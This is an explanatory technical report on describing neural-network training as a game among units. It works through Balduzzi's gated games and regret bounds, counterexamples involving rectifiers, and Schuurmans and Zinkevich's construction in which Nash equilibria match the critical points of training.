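# Neural networks as games between their units, and what equilibria say about learned features

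## The idea, and the game theory it needs

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, and training sets those numbers so that the function performs a task, such as naming the object in a photograph. The usual account treats training as a single optimization problem, in which one procedure reduces one measure of error. A smaller line of work describes the network as a game. Game theory is the branch of mathematics that studies situations in which each participant's result depends on what the others do. Here the participants are parts of the network, and each adjusts its own numbers to improve its own result. The natural end point is a state in which no part can do better by changing alone.

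Game theorists call a state an equilibrium when no part can do better by changing alone. If a network's equilibria had recognizable properties, they might help explain why the network learned one thing and not another. But when every part has the same measure of error, being at an equilibrium may mean little more than that ordinary training has converged.

### Networks and training

The basic part of a network is the unit, or artificial neuron. A unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds the products and usually passes the sum through a nonlinear function, such as the rectifier, which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A linear unit outputs the sum itself. Units are arranged in layers. The first layer receives the input, each later layer receives the outputs of the layer before it, and the last layer produces the network's output. A layer's representation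 is the pattern of activity by which it encodes an input. A feature is the property of the input, such as a vertical edge in an image, that a unit or a direction in a layer's activity responds to.

To judge a setting of the weights, one runs the network on examples with known answers and computes the loss, a number that grows as the outputs move away from those answers. The gradient of the loss is the list of its slopes, one for each weight, and each slope gives the rate at which the loss changes when that weight alone increases slightly. Gradient descent changes every weight by a small amount against its slope:

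w ← w − η · (slope of the loss in w)

Here η is the step size, a small positive number. The procedure stops only at a critical point, where all the slopes are zero. A critical point can be a minimum, a maximum or a saddle (a point from which the loss falls in some directions and rises in others).

Large networks have far too many weights for anyone to measure each slope separately. Backpropagation obtains them all in one backward sweep, by the chain rule of calculus. Balduzzi (2016), in *Deep Online Convex Optimization with Gated Games*, writes the rule for unit j as

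δj = Σk δk · wjk · h′j

where δj is the slope of the loss in the sum that unit j computes, k runs over the units that receive j's output, wjk is the weight on the connection from j to k, and h′j is the slope of j's nonlinear function. The slope for a weight into unit j is then δj times the number that arrives over that connection.

The smallest network in which this matters is a chain of two linear units. The first unit multiplies an input of 1 by w1, and the second multiplies the result by w2, so the output is w1·w2. The target is 1 and the loss is the squared error, (w1·w2 − 1)². If the weights start at w1 = 0.5 and w2 = 1, the output is 0.5 and the loss is 0.25. In the backward pass, the slope of the loss with respect to the output is 2·(0.5 − 1) = −1. The slope for w2 is −1 times the second unit's input of 0.5, or −0.5, and the slope for w1 is −1 times w2 times the first unit's input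 of 1, or −1. With a step size of 0.1, w1 becomes 0.6 and w2 becomes 1.05, which raises the output to 0.63 and lowers the loss to about 0.137. The slope for each weight has the other weight as a factor, which explains nearly all of the chain's unusual behavior.

### The chain as a game

*Deep Learning Games* (Schuurmans and Zinkevich, 2016) treats the training of a network as a game. It starts from the textbook definition, in which a game consists of a set of players, a set of actions for each player, and a function for each player that gives its payoff for every combination of actions. A loss is a payoff with the sign reversed, so a player that raises its payoff lowers its loss. All players act at the same time, without knowing the others' choices.

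In the chain, the players are the two units. Each unit's action is its weight, and each unit's loss is the loss of the whole network, so this is a shared-loss game. A unit "chooses" its weight only in the sense that some rule sets the weight using that unit's payoff as the criterion.

A best response is the action that gives a player its highest payoff while the other players' actions stay fixed. For the first unit, hold w2 at some value other than zero and rewrite the loss:

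(w1·w2 − 1)² = w2² · (w1 − 1/w2)²

When w2 is not zero, this is a parabola in w1 with its minimum at w1 = 1/w2, where the loss is zero. So the first unit's best response is w1 = 1/w2, and by symmetry the second unit's is w2 = 1/w1. If w2 is zero, the output is zero and the loss is 1 for every w1, so every w1 is a best response.

In a Nash equilibrium, every player's action is a best response to the others, so no player can gain by changing its own action alone. Every point with w1·w2 = 1 is a Nash equilibrium because the loss there is zero. These points form a hyperbola that includes (1, 1), (2, 0.5) and (−100, −0.01). At these equilibria, the first unit can therefore pass on any number except zero. The report later returns to the question of which features an equilibrium does not determine.

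The origin, (0, 0), is also an equilibrium. When w2 is zero, the first unit can't change the loss by changing w1, and the same is true of the second unit when w1 is zero. But the loss there is 1, and the origin is a saddle point, not a local minimum. Moving both weights to 0.1 lowers the loss to 0.9801, while moving one to 0.1 and the other to −0.1 raises it to 1.0201. The origin is still a Nash equilibrium because lowering the loss requires changing both weights together, and a Nash equilibrium only requires that no player can do better by changing its own choice alone.

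Economists are familiar with games that have one good and one poor equilibrium. Kandasamy's university lecture slides, *General Sum Games*, use the stag hunt as an example. Two hunters each pursue a stag or a hare. Catching the stag takes both of them and yields 4 to each. If both pursue the hare, each gets 1. If only one pursues the hare, that hunter gets 2 and the other gets nothing. Both pursuing the stag is an equilibrium, and so is both pursuing the hare. The poor equilibrium is harder to leave in the stag hunt than in the chain. If only one hunter switches to the stag, that hunter's payoff falls from 1 to 0, and the stag becomes the better choice only when the other hunter pursues it with a probability above one third. At the origin of the chain, a unit that moves loses nothing, and once one weight differs even slightly from zero, the other unit has a best response that brings the loss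 to zero.

The equilibria of the chain are exactly its critical points. In any shared-loss game with a smooth loss and unrestricted weights, every equilibrium is a critical point, because a player at its best response must have zero slope in its own weights. The converse holds for the chain because each unit's loss, as a function of its own weight, is a parabola or, when the other weight is zero, a flat line, and every point of zero slope on either is a best response. In other games the converse can fail, because a player whose loss has several dips could be at the bottom of a shallow one and still lower its loss by jumping to a deeper one. A critical point there would not be an equilibrium.

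### Common, private and opposed payoffs

Shared-loss games are a special case of potential games. In a potential game, a single function, called the potential, changes by exactly as much as a player's payoff whenever that player alone changes its action. In a shared-loss game, the potential is the common payoff. Kandasamy shows that if the players of a potential game take turns, each moving only when the move improves its own payoff, then every move raises the potential and play can never return to an earlier state. If the number of possible actions is finite, play must therefore stop at an equilibrium. In other games, play can cycle forever. For example, a driver parks illegally while nobody inspects, so the inspector begins to inspect, the driver goes back to legal parking, the inspector stops, and the cycle repeats.

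The order of moves decides where the chain ends up. From (0.5, 1), a best response by the first unit leads to (1, 1), and a best response by the second leads to (0.5, 2). If both respond at once, they arrive at (1, 2), where the output is 2 and the loss has risen from 0.25 to 1. The next simultaneous response takes them back to (0.5, 1), and they alternate between these two points forever. Gradient descent also changes both weights at once, but a small enough step avoids this overshoot.

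A potential can exist even when the players have different losses. Suppose that the first unit pays an additional penalty of 0.1·w1² for the size of its weight, while the second still has only the network's loss. The function (w1·w2 − 1)² + 0.1·w1² is a potential for this game, because the penalty does not change when w2 does. But the penalty changes the equilibria. At any point of the hyperbola, the first unit can now lower its loss by shrinking its weight a little, and the second can then lower its own by enlarging w2 to restore the product. If the weights must stay between −10 and 10, this continues until w2 reaches a limit. Apart from the origin, the only equilibria are w2 = 10 with w1 just under 0.1, and the same pair with both signs reversed. The penalty thus reduces a curve of solutions to two points, where the network loss is about one millionth. Ordinary minimization of the potential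 within the same limits would find the same two points. Separate payoffs take a game beyond optimizing a single function only when no potential exists.

The penalty also introduces an externality, which is a harm or benefit to others that a player's own payoff doesn't include. A larger w2 lets the first unit keep a small weight, which reduces its penalty, but the second unit's loss doesn't include this reduction. A shared-loss game has no externalities, because every player's loss is the entire common loss.

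The opposite extreme from a shared loss is a zero-sum game, in which the players' payoffs add up to zero. The original chain becomes such a game if the second unit maximizes the loss while the first minimizes it. No point on the hyperbola is then an equilibrium, because the second unit can increase the loss by moving its weight in either direction. If the weights are unlimited, the only equilibrium is the origin, so the saddle point that counts as a failure when the units share a loss is the solution to this game.

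### Play over many rounds

A best response is defined against fixed actions by the other players, but during training those actions change. Regret allows for this by measuring how much worse a player did over many rounds than it would have done with the best single action chosen in hindsight. Dividing it by the number of rounds gives the regret per round. The units that alternate between (0.5, 1) and (1, 2) have an average loss of 0.625. If the first unit had kept its weight at 0.6, the best fixed choice, while the second still alternated between 1 and 2, the average loss would have been 0.1. So the first unit's regret is 0.525 per round, and the second unit's is the same.

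A no-regret algorithm is a rule under which the regret per round shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows. Balduzzi stresses that this guarantee holds even if the other players act as adversaries. For players with convex losses (a straight line between two points on the graph never passes below it), several familiar methods are no-regret, including a version of gradient descent.

A coarse correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution over joint actions from which no player gains on average by switching to one fixed action. The lecture notes by Barakat (2025), *Learning (Coarse)-Correlated Equilibria in General-Sum Games*, give the central result that if all players have vanishing regret, the distribution of the joint actions they have played approaches the set of these equilibria. The alternating units' play is not such an equilibrium, because each unit would gain 0.525 a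 round by settling on one weight.

Coarse correlated equilibrium is a weaker notion than Nash equilibrium. The University of Pennsylvania's *Algorithmic Game Theory* notes explain that every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, and every correlated equilibrium is a coarse correlated one. Simple learning rules reach the set of coarse correlated equilibria, while finding even one Nash equilibrium can be computationally hard. But these rules reach a distribution over the history of play, which need not single out one setting of the weights. In the chain, for example, a coin toss between (1, 1) and (2, 0.5) is a coarse correlated equilibrium because the loss is zero either way. The average of the two settings, (1.5, 0.75), is not an equilibrium of any kind, because its product is 1.125 rather than 1.

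The price of anarchy is the loss at the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest attainable loss. In the chain, the worst equilibrium has a loss of 1 and the lowest attainable loss is 0, so the ratio has no finite value. If the network instead has two examples, both with input 1 but with right answers 0 and 2, the average loss becomes (w1·w2 − 1)² + 1. Its minimum is 1 and its value at the origin, the worst equilibrium, is 2, so the price of anarchy is 2.

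### Why anyone would describe a network this way

The first reason is mathematical. A network's loss is hard to analyse as a whole because it is not a convex function of all the weights together. In the chain, for example, the loss is 0 at (1, 1) and at (−1, −1), but 1 at the origin, halfway between them. With w2 fixed, however, the loss is just a parabola in the first unit's weight. Balduzzi therefore proposes breaking a network into "interacting optimizers", each easier to analyse than the whole, and using results about games to combine the analyses. Backpropagation handles communication by sending each unit the slope it needs for its update, and each unit's update rule handles optimization. The next section discusses how far the simplicity of the single unit extends beyond linear networks.

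The second reason concerns what networks learn. In *Grammars for Games*, Balduzzi complains that the field has no formal definition of a representation and that researchers just recognize one when they see it. The essay defines a representation as a function that locally solves an optimization problem. In a game among layers, what one layer learns is then useful to another if play is guaranteed to reach a local solution of their shared objective. Balduzzi traces the idea of a network as a society of simple agents back to the "shrieking demons" of Pandemonium, Selfridge's 1958 model.

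*Grammars for Games* also raises the most obvious objection to the approach, which is that it is too general. Any network becomes a game if we call its units players. Little is known in general about minimizing non-convex functions, and having many players each minimize one does not make the problem easier. The description is useful only when the particular game has enough structure for us to prove a theorem about it, or when its payoffs lead to a result that the common loss would not.

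Games between the units of one network are different from the better-known games between whole networks. In a generative adversarial network, one network produces artificial images from random noise and a second estimates the probability that an image is fake. The second network minimizes a loss that the first maximizes. Backpropagation works as usual within each network, but *Grammars for Games* describes the gradient as changing sign between them, because their objectives differ. Since the two networks are designed to oppose each other, the system is clearly a game, but treating a single network with a single loss as a game requires an argument.

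To define such a game, we choose its players, their actions and their payoffs, and the sections below vary all three. The players can be units, layers, the attention heads that work in parallel within a layer of a language model, or whole paths from input to output. *Grammars for Games* points out that the same formalism applies at every scale. In a training game, a player's action is its weights, as in the chain. In an activation game, the weights stay fixed and the action is the player's output for a given input. The payoff may be the loss of the whole network, that loss plus a private term, or a reward that each player computes from its own surroundings.

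## Units as players in linear and rectifier networks

In the chain of two linear units, each unit's loss is a parabola when the other unit's weight is fixed. David Balduzzi built a theory of training on this observation. In *Deep Online Convex Optimization by Putting Forecaster to Sleep* (2015), he treated every unit of a network as a player and connected backpropagation to online convex optimization, the theory of no-regret algorithms for convex losses. He reworked the argument in 2016 with new terminology and explicit convergence rates. Both papers give every unit the loss of the whole network, whereas his earlier "cortical prediction markets" gave neurons their own rewards.

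The theory addressed why methods such as AdaGrad, a variant of gradient descent whose guarantees cover only convex problems, worked well for training neural networks, whose losses are not convex. If each unit, as one of the "interacting optimizers", has a convex problem of its own, the guarantees might apply to the units even though they do not apply to the whole network.

*Grammars for Games* gives the general form of this idea. Each round of play has a query phase, in which the players' weights enter the forward computation, and a response phase, in which information about slopes travels back to the players. Balduzzi calls such a game a grammar if the response phase gives the players enough information to find a local optimum of a common objective. Backpropagation qualifies because the chain rule gives exact slopes. Kickback also qualifies. It broadcasts a single number, the slope of the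 loss with respect to the network's output, and each layer estimates the rest from the activity of its neighbours. If all weights are positive, the estimates have the same sign as the true slopes, so small steps still reduce the loss. However, having this information does not guarantee that the players reach an optimum at any particular rate, so Balduzzi turned to the individual units to find such a guarantee.

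### The residue that a unit fits

Multiplying out the output of a linear network gives a sum with one term for every path from an input to the output. Each term is the value of the input times all the weights along the path. Now choose a unit j and separate the paths that pass through it from the paths that avoid it. A path through j consists of a route from an input to j and a route from j to the output, and every incoming route combines with every outgoing one. The sum over these paths therefore factors into a product:

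output = a · s + q

Here a is the activity of unit j, the sum over all paths into it. The outgoing path sum s adds up the paths from j to the output, each counted as the product of its weights, and q is the sum over all paths that avoid j. Signals only move forward, so neither s nor q contains any of the weights into j.

Suppose that unit j feeds two units in the next layer through weights of 1 and 3, and that each of those feeds the output through a weight of 0.5. Then s = 1 · 0.5 + 3 · 0.5 = 2. Suppose also that the paths avoiding j contribute 1 and that the target is 5. The squared error is

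(2a + 1 − 5)² = 4(a − 2)²

The other paths leave 4 of the target unexplained, and since the network doubles whatever unit j produces, its ideal activity is 2. For any target y and any s other than zero, the same rearrangement gives

(a · s + q − y)² = s² · (a − (y − q)/s)²

Balduzzi calls (y − q)/s the residue and s² the influence. Because a is a weighted sum of the unit's inputs, the unit's problem is a linear regression with the residue as the target and the error multiplied by the influence. For the first unit of the chain, s = w2, q = 0 and y = 1, so the residue is 1/w2. If s is zero, as it is for this unit at the origin, the unit's weights have no effect on the loss.

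Because s contains only weights, it is the same for every example in the training set, while q and the target vary. The unit's task is then an ordinary least-squares fit, but the target of that fit depends on the other units. If the other paths in the example contributed 3 instead of 1, unit j's ideal activity would fall from 2 to 1, even though the data and its own inputs had not changed. The decomposition thus gives a unit's exact best response only with respect to the current behavior of the rest of the network.

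In a convex game, each player chooses from a bounded convex set and has a loss that is convex in its own action. Linear networks meet this definition if the loss is convex in the output and every unit's weights stay within fixed limits. Layers could serve as players just as well, because the output is linear in all the weights of one layer together when the other layers are fixed. Balduzzi mistakenly claims that convexity fails for the weights of a whole layer even in a linear network.

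### Rectifiers as gates

Nonlinear units do not fit this scheme. A unit's outgoing path sum can be positive or negative, so its activation function h preserves convexity in every case only if both h and −h are convex, which is true only of a straight line. The rectifier max(0, a), for example, is convex, but its negative is not.

Balduzzi gets around this by treating the rectifier as a gate. For a given input, the rectifier's slope is 1 if the unit passes its sum on and 0 if the unit outputs zero. A unit that outputs zero in the forward pass therefore receives no error in the backward pass, and its weights do not change. The active units form a linear network for that input, and the path-sum formula applies to this network if the sums include only paths whose units are all active.

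The 2015 paper describes inactive players as asleep and calls the games "circadian", while the 2016 paper calls them gated games. Each round begins when an extra player, the environment, presents an example with its correct answer. The gates then determine which units are active. Active units incur the network's loss and update their weights, while inactive units incur no loss and do nothing.

Balduzzi extends the scheme to the other components of the image-recognition networks of the time. Max-pooling, which passes on only the largest of several outputs, makes the units behind the smaller outputs inactive. Dropout, which switches units off at random during training, is a random gate. A convolutional network applies the same weights at many positions in an image, and the units that share a set of weights count as one player. The scheme does not cover smooth functions such as the sigmoid,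 or leaky rectifiers, which multiply negative sums by 0.01 instead of zero and so never switch off completely.

### Low regret and the convergence theorem

A unit that is inactive for most examples has no chance to learn from them, so Balduzzi counts only the rounds in which it is active. If unit j is active in Tj rounds and ℓt is its loss in round t as a function of its own weights, its gated regret is

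(1/Tj) · [ Σt ℓt(weights played in round t) − min over w of Σt ℓt(w) ]

where both sums run over the active rounds. (The printed formula has a supremum in place of the minimum, evidently a slip.) Take a unit with a single weight that is active in two rounds out of four, with an influence of 1 and an input of 1 in both active rounds, and with residues of 1 and then 3. If it plays a weight of 1 both times, its losses are 0 and 4, an average of 2. A fixed weight of 2 would have cost 1 in each round. The gated regret is therefore 1, and the two inactive rounds do not dilute it.

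Under this definition, a unit that never becomes active has no gated regret, even if the network would benefit if it were active. Balduzzi acknowledges this apparent loophole and replies that players do not control when they are inactive. That reply is only partly convincing, because a unit's own weights help determine whether the weighted sum of its inputs is positive.

Suppose every unit has a gated regret of at most ε. Then, for any losses, the uniform distribution over the joint actions played so far is an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium, with the definition adapted to players who are sometimes inactive. When this distribution is restricted to the rounds in which unit j was active, the unit's expected loss is its average loss over those rounds. By the regret bound, no fixed weight vector would have lowered that loss by more than ε, which is the condition the adapted definition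 requires.

Convexity matters for showing that the regret is low in the first place. A convex loss never lies below its tangent, so the amount by which the played weights did worse than some alternative is at most the slope times the distance between the two. Adding up these amounts over many steps of gradient descent gives the bound in the 2016 paper:

gated regret of unit j ≤ (3/2) · D · G · B / √Tj

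D is the largest distance between any two weight vectors that unit j may use. G is an upper limit on the length of j's input vector, B is an upper limit on the size of the backpropagated error δj, and Tj is again the number of rounds in which j is active. In the t-th active round the step size is D/(BG√t), and if the step takes the weight vector outside the permitted set, the algorithm moves it back to the nearest point inside. With D = 2 and G = B = 1, the bound is 0.3 after 100 active rounds and 0.03 after 10,000. A unit that is active on one example in a hundred would need a million rounds of training to reach 0.03. G and B depend on the other units, because those units' outputs are j's inputs and their weights scale the error that j receives.

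Balduzzi combines these steps to prove that rectifier networks trained by a no-regret algorithm approach a coarse correlated equilibrium, and hence critical points, at a rate set by the units' gated regret. The theorem requires hard limits on weights, which he notes engineers do not usually impose. The guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses the examples, so it is conservative for ordinary training on random samples.

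The final step, from coarse correlated equilibrium to critical point, is weaker than it looks. Balduzzi described such an equilibrium in 2015 as a slightly stronger notion than a critical point. The chain from the previous section shows that it can be weaker. Let the first unit keep its weight at 0 while the second alternates between 1 and −1. The output is always 0 and the loss is always 1. The second unit has no influence, so it cannot gain by changing. If the first unit switches to a fixed weight w, its average loss becomes

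½ · [(w − 1)² + (−w − 1)²] = w² + 1

which is lowest at w = 0. Neither unit has any regret, and the even mixture of (0, 1) and (0, −1) is a coarse correlated equilibrium. But at both points the slope of the loss in w1 is not zero, so neither is a critical point.

The 2016 proof closes the gap with the claim that no-regret algorithms converge to a single point, where the slope is either zero or undefined. Regret can vanish without play settling down, as with the alternating unit, so convergence to one point needs a separate argument. The theorem in the 2015 paper is also limited, because it concerns the average of play over all of training, while in practice people use only the final weights. Balduzzi acknowledged this and thought the two would probably be close after long training on large datasets, but he did not prove it.

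### A gate further downstream

The proof that units have convex losses has a more serious gap. Balduzzi writes the output as a · s + q, where s and q are sums over active paths, and treats both sums as constant while the weights into unit j vary. They are constant in a linear network, but in a rectifier network a change in j's activity can switch on or off a rectifier that lies between j and the output, which changes both sums.

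The following counterexample is an independent check and does not come from Balduzzi's papers. A rectifier unit j receives an input of 1 through a weight w, which is positive, so j is active and outputs w. A second unit has a constant output of 1. Both feed a downstream rectifier, unit j through a weight of 1 and the second unit through a weight of −1, and the downstream rectifier feeds the output through a weight of 1. The target is 1, so the loss is

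(max(0, w − 1) − 1)²

For w between 0 and 1, the downstream rectifier is off and the loss is 1. Above 1, the loss is (w − 2)², which reaches zero at w = 2. At w = 1.1, halfway between w = 0.2 and w = 2, the loss is 0.81. This exceeds 0.5, the average of the losses at those two points, so the loss is not convex for positive w. Unit j is active at all three points, so the loss is not convex even while unit j's own gate stays on.

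Suppose training starts with w = 0.5. The downstream rectifier outputs zero and passes back no error, so j's slope is zero. The slopes of all the other weights are also zero, so gradient descent never changes any weight. But a fixed weight of 2 would have reduced the loss from 1 to 0 in every round. Unit j's gated regret therefore stays at 1, although the bound requires it to shrink towards zero. The regret bound for gradient descent is thus false for this network if "loss" means the network's actual loss.

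The starting point is also a critical point without being a Nash equilibrium, since unit j alone could jump to w = 2 and gain. In rectifier networks, an equilibrium can thus demand more than a zero gradient, but gradient descent need not find one. (Schuurmans and Zinkevich remove this mismatch with a different choice of players.)

Weights shared between positions cause the same problem without a second layer of rectifiers. Suppose a convolutional unit with a single weight w receives 1 at one position and −1 at another. If the output adds the unit's two activities, it equals the absolute value of w. With a target of 1, the loss is zero at w = 1 and w = −1 but close to 1 for weights near zero. In Balduzzi's scheme, this player is active at every weight except zero.

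The regret formula is hard to interpret even for an ordinary unit with only linear units after it, because it compares the weights played with alternatives that might have switched the unit off. Taken literally, the rule that inactive players incur no loss would make switching off the best alternative in every round. The formula makes sense as a measure of learning only if it evaluates each alternative as though the gate had stayed open.

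Rister and Rubin (2016) proved in *Piecewise convexity of artificial neural networks* that the loss of a rectifier network is piecewise convex as a function of one layer's weights when the other layers are fixed. The space of that layer's weights divides into a finite number of convex regions, and the loss is convex within each region but not necessarily across their boundaries. Under additional conditions, wherever gradient descent settles, changing any single layer cannot reduce the loss without leaving that layer's current region. Rister and Rubin also show that such points can be very poor. Training data can be chosen so that even a single rectifier unit with squared error has local minima arbitrarily far apart, both in their weights and in their losses.

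### A repair that changes the comparison

Balduzzi, McWilliams and Butler-Yeoman (2016; conference version 2017) obtain a convergence guarantee differently in *Neural Taylor Approximations*. In each round, they replace the network's output with its first-order Taylor approximation, the linear function of the weights that has the same value and slopes as the output at the current weights. Applying the original loss to this approximation gives the Taylor loss. The Taylor loss has the same value and slope as the true loss at the current weights, so gradient descent takes the same step on both. It is also convex, because it applies a convex function to a linear one.

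The regret argument now works, and it shows that the average training loss over N rounds is at most the lowest average Taylor loss that any fixed set of weights achieves, plus a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. The theorem assumes bounded slopes and weights, and it holds separately for the whole network, each layer and each unit. Balduzzi and colleagues describe the approach as more direct and more general than the game-theoretic one, but they do not present it as a correction.

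This result only partly repairs the earlier claim, because it compares a unit's alternatives by their Taylor loss rather than their loss in the real network. For a rectifier network, the Taylor approximation fixes which units are active. In the counterexample at w = 0.5, the downstream rectifier therefore stays off in the approximation whatever weight unit j takes. Every alternative has a Taylor loss of 1, so the unit has no regret by this measure and can stay at a loss of 1 indefinitely without contradicting the theorem. The result does not show that the unit lacks a better alternative in the real network, so it does not restore the equilibrium theorem. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee also holds for a network of more than 100 layers that learns nothing because slopes fail to pass through it, since the Taylor losses then have no good solutions either.

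Their experiments used two small networks, one that compressed and reconstructed images of handwritten digits and one that classified small photographs. After training, they computed the best fixed weights for the Taylor losses encountered during training. The total regret of individual units and of layers grew roughly as √N under three different training algorithms. This is the worst case the theorem allows, so the networks caught up with the best fixed weights surprisingly slowly. They suggest that this happens because training keeps entering new gate patterns whose Taylor losses have better solutions. On this account, finding a good gate pattern is harder than optimizing within one, and unit-wise convexity helps only with the optimization.

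### Weights as the gradient of a gain

The 2016 paper also makes a claim about what units learn. Its Corollary 2 concerns a network trained by gradient descent with a fixed step size η and no limits on the weights. For unit j, define the accumulated gain of a weight vector w as

gain(w) = −η · Σt ℓt(w) + w · w(1)

where the sum runs over the rounds in which j was active, the other players' actions are those they took in each round, and w(1) is the unit's initial weight vector. The corollary states that j's weight vector after training is the gradient of this gain. The unit's output for a new input is the rate at which the gain increases in the direction of that input, or zero if that rate is negative. Balduzzi presents this as a direct connection between correlated equilibria and representation learning, because the distribution of past play, which defines the equilibrium, also defines the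 gain.

It is hard to find more in the corollary than the update rule itself. Adding up the updates of gradient descent over the active rounds gives

final weights = w(1) − η · Σt δt · xt

with xt for the inputs to the unit in round t and δt for its error. The gradient of the gain is the same sum in different notation. Even this requires some care. The updates use slopes at the weights the unit had in each round, while the gradient of the gain uses slopes at a single weight vector. If a unit with one weight starts at 0, has a loss of (w − 1)² in every round and takes steps with η = 0.1, it reaches 0.2 and then 0.36. The gradient of its gain at 0.36 is 0.256. The two agree exactly if one replaces each round's loss with its tangent at the weights then in use, as Balduzzi does in a second version of the game in which all losses are linear.

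The sum contains some information about features. It expresses the unit's weights as the initial weights plus a combination of the inputs that reached the unit while it was active, so inputs that never activated it contributed nothing. The formula holds after any number of training rounds, whether or not play is near an equilibrium. The errors δt also depend on everything the other units did during training. Balduzzi calls the corollary more conceptual than practical and writes that it "does not eliminate the complexity of deep representations", because the distribution of past play on which those representations depend is extremely complicated.

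## A game whose equilibria are exactly the critical points of training

In the rectifier example of the previous section, a unit was stuck at a critical point although a distant value of its weight would have reduced the loss to zero. Critical points and Nash equilibria can therefore differ when every unit's payoff is the network's actual loss. Schuurmans and Zinkevich, working independently of Balduzzi, built a game in which the two coincide. They kept a player for each unit's weights and added players for the nonlinear functions and for the loss.

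### One layer, two players

The construction is easiest to follow for a model with a single layer, whose loss is a convex function of the weighted sums it computes. One player, the protagonist, chooses the weights. The other, the antagonist, chooses a straight line for each training example (or a flat surface, if the model has several outputs) that never rises above that example's loss. Neither player knows the other's choice. The antagonist's payoff is the average height of its lines at the model's outputs, and the protagonist receives the negative of that, so the game is zero-sum.

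With a single weight w, an input of 1 and the loss (w − 1)², the only equilibrium is the minimum of the loss, at w = 1. When w = 0.5, the highest line the antagonist can offer at that point is the tangent, 0.75 − w. The protagonist then gains by raising w, and the further it raises w, the more it gains. When w = 1, the tangent is flat at height zero and neither player can gain.

The general proof follows the same steps. Only one line can touch a smooth convex function at a given point without rising above it anywhere, so the antagonist's best response is always the tangent. The protagonist then has a linear payoff whose slope is the negative of the training loss's slope. The protagonist can increase this payoff unless the slope is zero, and for a convex loss every point with zero slope is a global minimum. Conversely, every global minimum is an equilibrium when the antagonist plays the tangents.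 The same holds when the weights must stay inside a convex set, with the minimum taken over that set.

### A player for every nonlinear function

The loss of a deep network is not convex in its weights, so one antagonist is no longer enough. Schuurmans and Zinkevich also replace each activation function by a straight line. Every unit after the inputs has a protagonist and a "zanni", named after the servants and tricksters of commedia dell'arte. The protagonist chooses the weights into the unit. For each training example, the zanni chooses a straight line that stays below the unit's activation function. A single antagonist chooses lines below the loss, as before, and all the players move at once.

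The payoffs are computed by running the signal through the network with the zannis' lines in place of the activation functions. A zanni's payoff is the value of its line at the weighted sum that reaches its unit, added up over the examples. The antagonist's payoff is the average value of its lines at the resulting outputs. The protagonists all share one payoff, the negative of the antagonist's. Each zanni gains from a higher output of its own unit, regardless of the effect on the loss.

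Ordinary backpropagation computes the best responses of the zannis and the antagonist. In the forward pass, each zanni's best line is the tangent to the activation function at the sum its unit receives. The tangent equals the function at that point, so the zannis' lines reproduce the network's activities layer by layer, and the antagonist's tangent reproduces the loss. The slope of unit j's line is the factor h′j in the backpropagation rule, and the antagonist's slope is the slope of the loss in the output. Multiplying these slopes and the weights along the paths back from the output gives δj. The slope of each protagonist's payoff is therefore exactly the negative gradient of the loss.

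### Theorem 4

When weights have limits, training can come to rest at a point where the gradient is not zero. If the loss is (w − 1)² and w may not exceed 0.8, the best permitted weight is 0.8, where the slope is −0.4 and only the limit prevents a further increase. A Karush–Kuhn–Tucker point, or KKT point, covers both cases. If inequalities ci(θ) ≤ 0 define the permitted weights θ, a permitted point is a KKT point of the loss L when there are numbers μi such that

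−∇L(θ) = Σi μi · ∇ci(θ), with μi ≥ 0 and μi · ci(θ) = 0

The last condition means a limit counts only if the point lies on it. Either the gradient is zero, or the direction of steepest descent points straight out of the permitted set. In the example, c(w) = w − 0.8 and μ = 0.4.

A joint action is a Nash equilibrium of the deep game if and only if the protagonists' weights form a KKT point of the training loss and the zannis and the antagonist play their best responses to those weights (Theorem 4). These best responses are unique, so equilibria and KKT points correspond one to one. If the weights are unconstrained, the KKT points are the critical points of the loss. The theorem assumes that the loss and all activation functions are convex and differentiable. It also assumes that any constraints apply separately to each unit's incoming weights and meet a standard regularity condition, as linear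 constraints always do.

The proof relies on each protagonist's payoff being linear in its own weights when the other players' actions are fixed. For a linear payoff, weights that satisfy the KKT conditions are a global maximum, and therefore a best response. If the network's weights satisfy the KKT conditions, so do each unit's weights, and no protagonist can gain by changing its own. Conversely, if no protagonist can gain, each unit's weights satisfy their KKT conditions, which together are the conditions for the whole network.

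Squaring the output of the downstream rectifier in the earlier counterexample makes the rectifier smooth. The starting point w = 0.5 is still a critical point, but it is not an equilibrium when the payoff is the actual loss, because unit j could do better by moving to w = 2. Adding the zannis makes it an equilibrium, because the downstream zanni holds a flat line at zero, so no choice by unit j changes the output.

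In this construction, being an equilibrium of the shared loss means only that the gradient is zero, or that the equivalent condition holds at a limit. The equilibria therefore include saddles such as the origin of the two-unit chain, and Schuurmans and Zinkevich note that several players moving together could sometimes improve on an equilibrium. They add that an equilibrium reached in training is almost certain to be a local minimum rather than a saddle. But the result they cite for this concerns gradient descent, so it applies to one way of playing the game and not to the equilibria themselves.

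### Why the zannis must choose

Schuurmans and Zinkevich explain in an appendix that they did not use Balduzzi's gated games, in which the gates follow from the other players' actions, because it is sometimes unclear whether the gates respond when a unit changes its action or stay as they were. This matters because timing can change a game even when the payoffs stay the same. Suppose that two players each receive a dollar if both call heads or both call tails. If they call at the same time, they may not match, but if the second player hears the first, the second can always match. In Schuurmans and Zinkevich's game, a zanni moves at the same time as the other players, so its line stays fixed when a protagonist considers changing its action.

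*Formalizing Anthropomorphism* (Zinkevich and Schuurmans, 2017), a workshop paper presenting the work to game theorists, also gives a computational reason. If the lines changed automatically with the weights, a protagonist would have to work out how every later unit would respond, which is hard. With the lines fixed, its best response is easy to compute. The ordinary definition of regret also applies, so the game doesn't need anything like gated regret.

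In the published reviews from the machine-learning conference NIPS (2016), one referee asked whether the zannis add anything, because backpropagation already supplies their best responses and could define the protagonists' payoffs directly. The referee is right about training, since the experiments use backpropagation for the zannis and no zanni ever learns. But the theorem needs some record of where the tangents to the loss were taken, which the zannis' and the antagonist's actions provide. If a unit's payoff were defined by the tangent at that unit's own weights, the tangent would move with every alternative the unit considered. Since a tangent equals the curve at the point where they touch, the payoff would then be the actual loss again.

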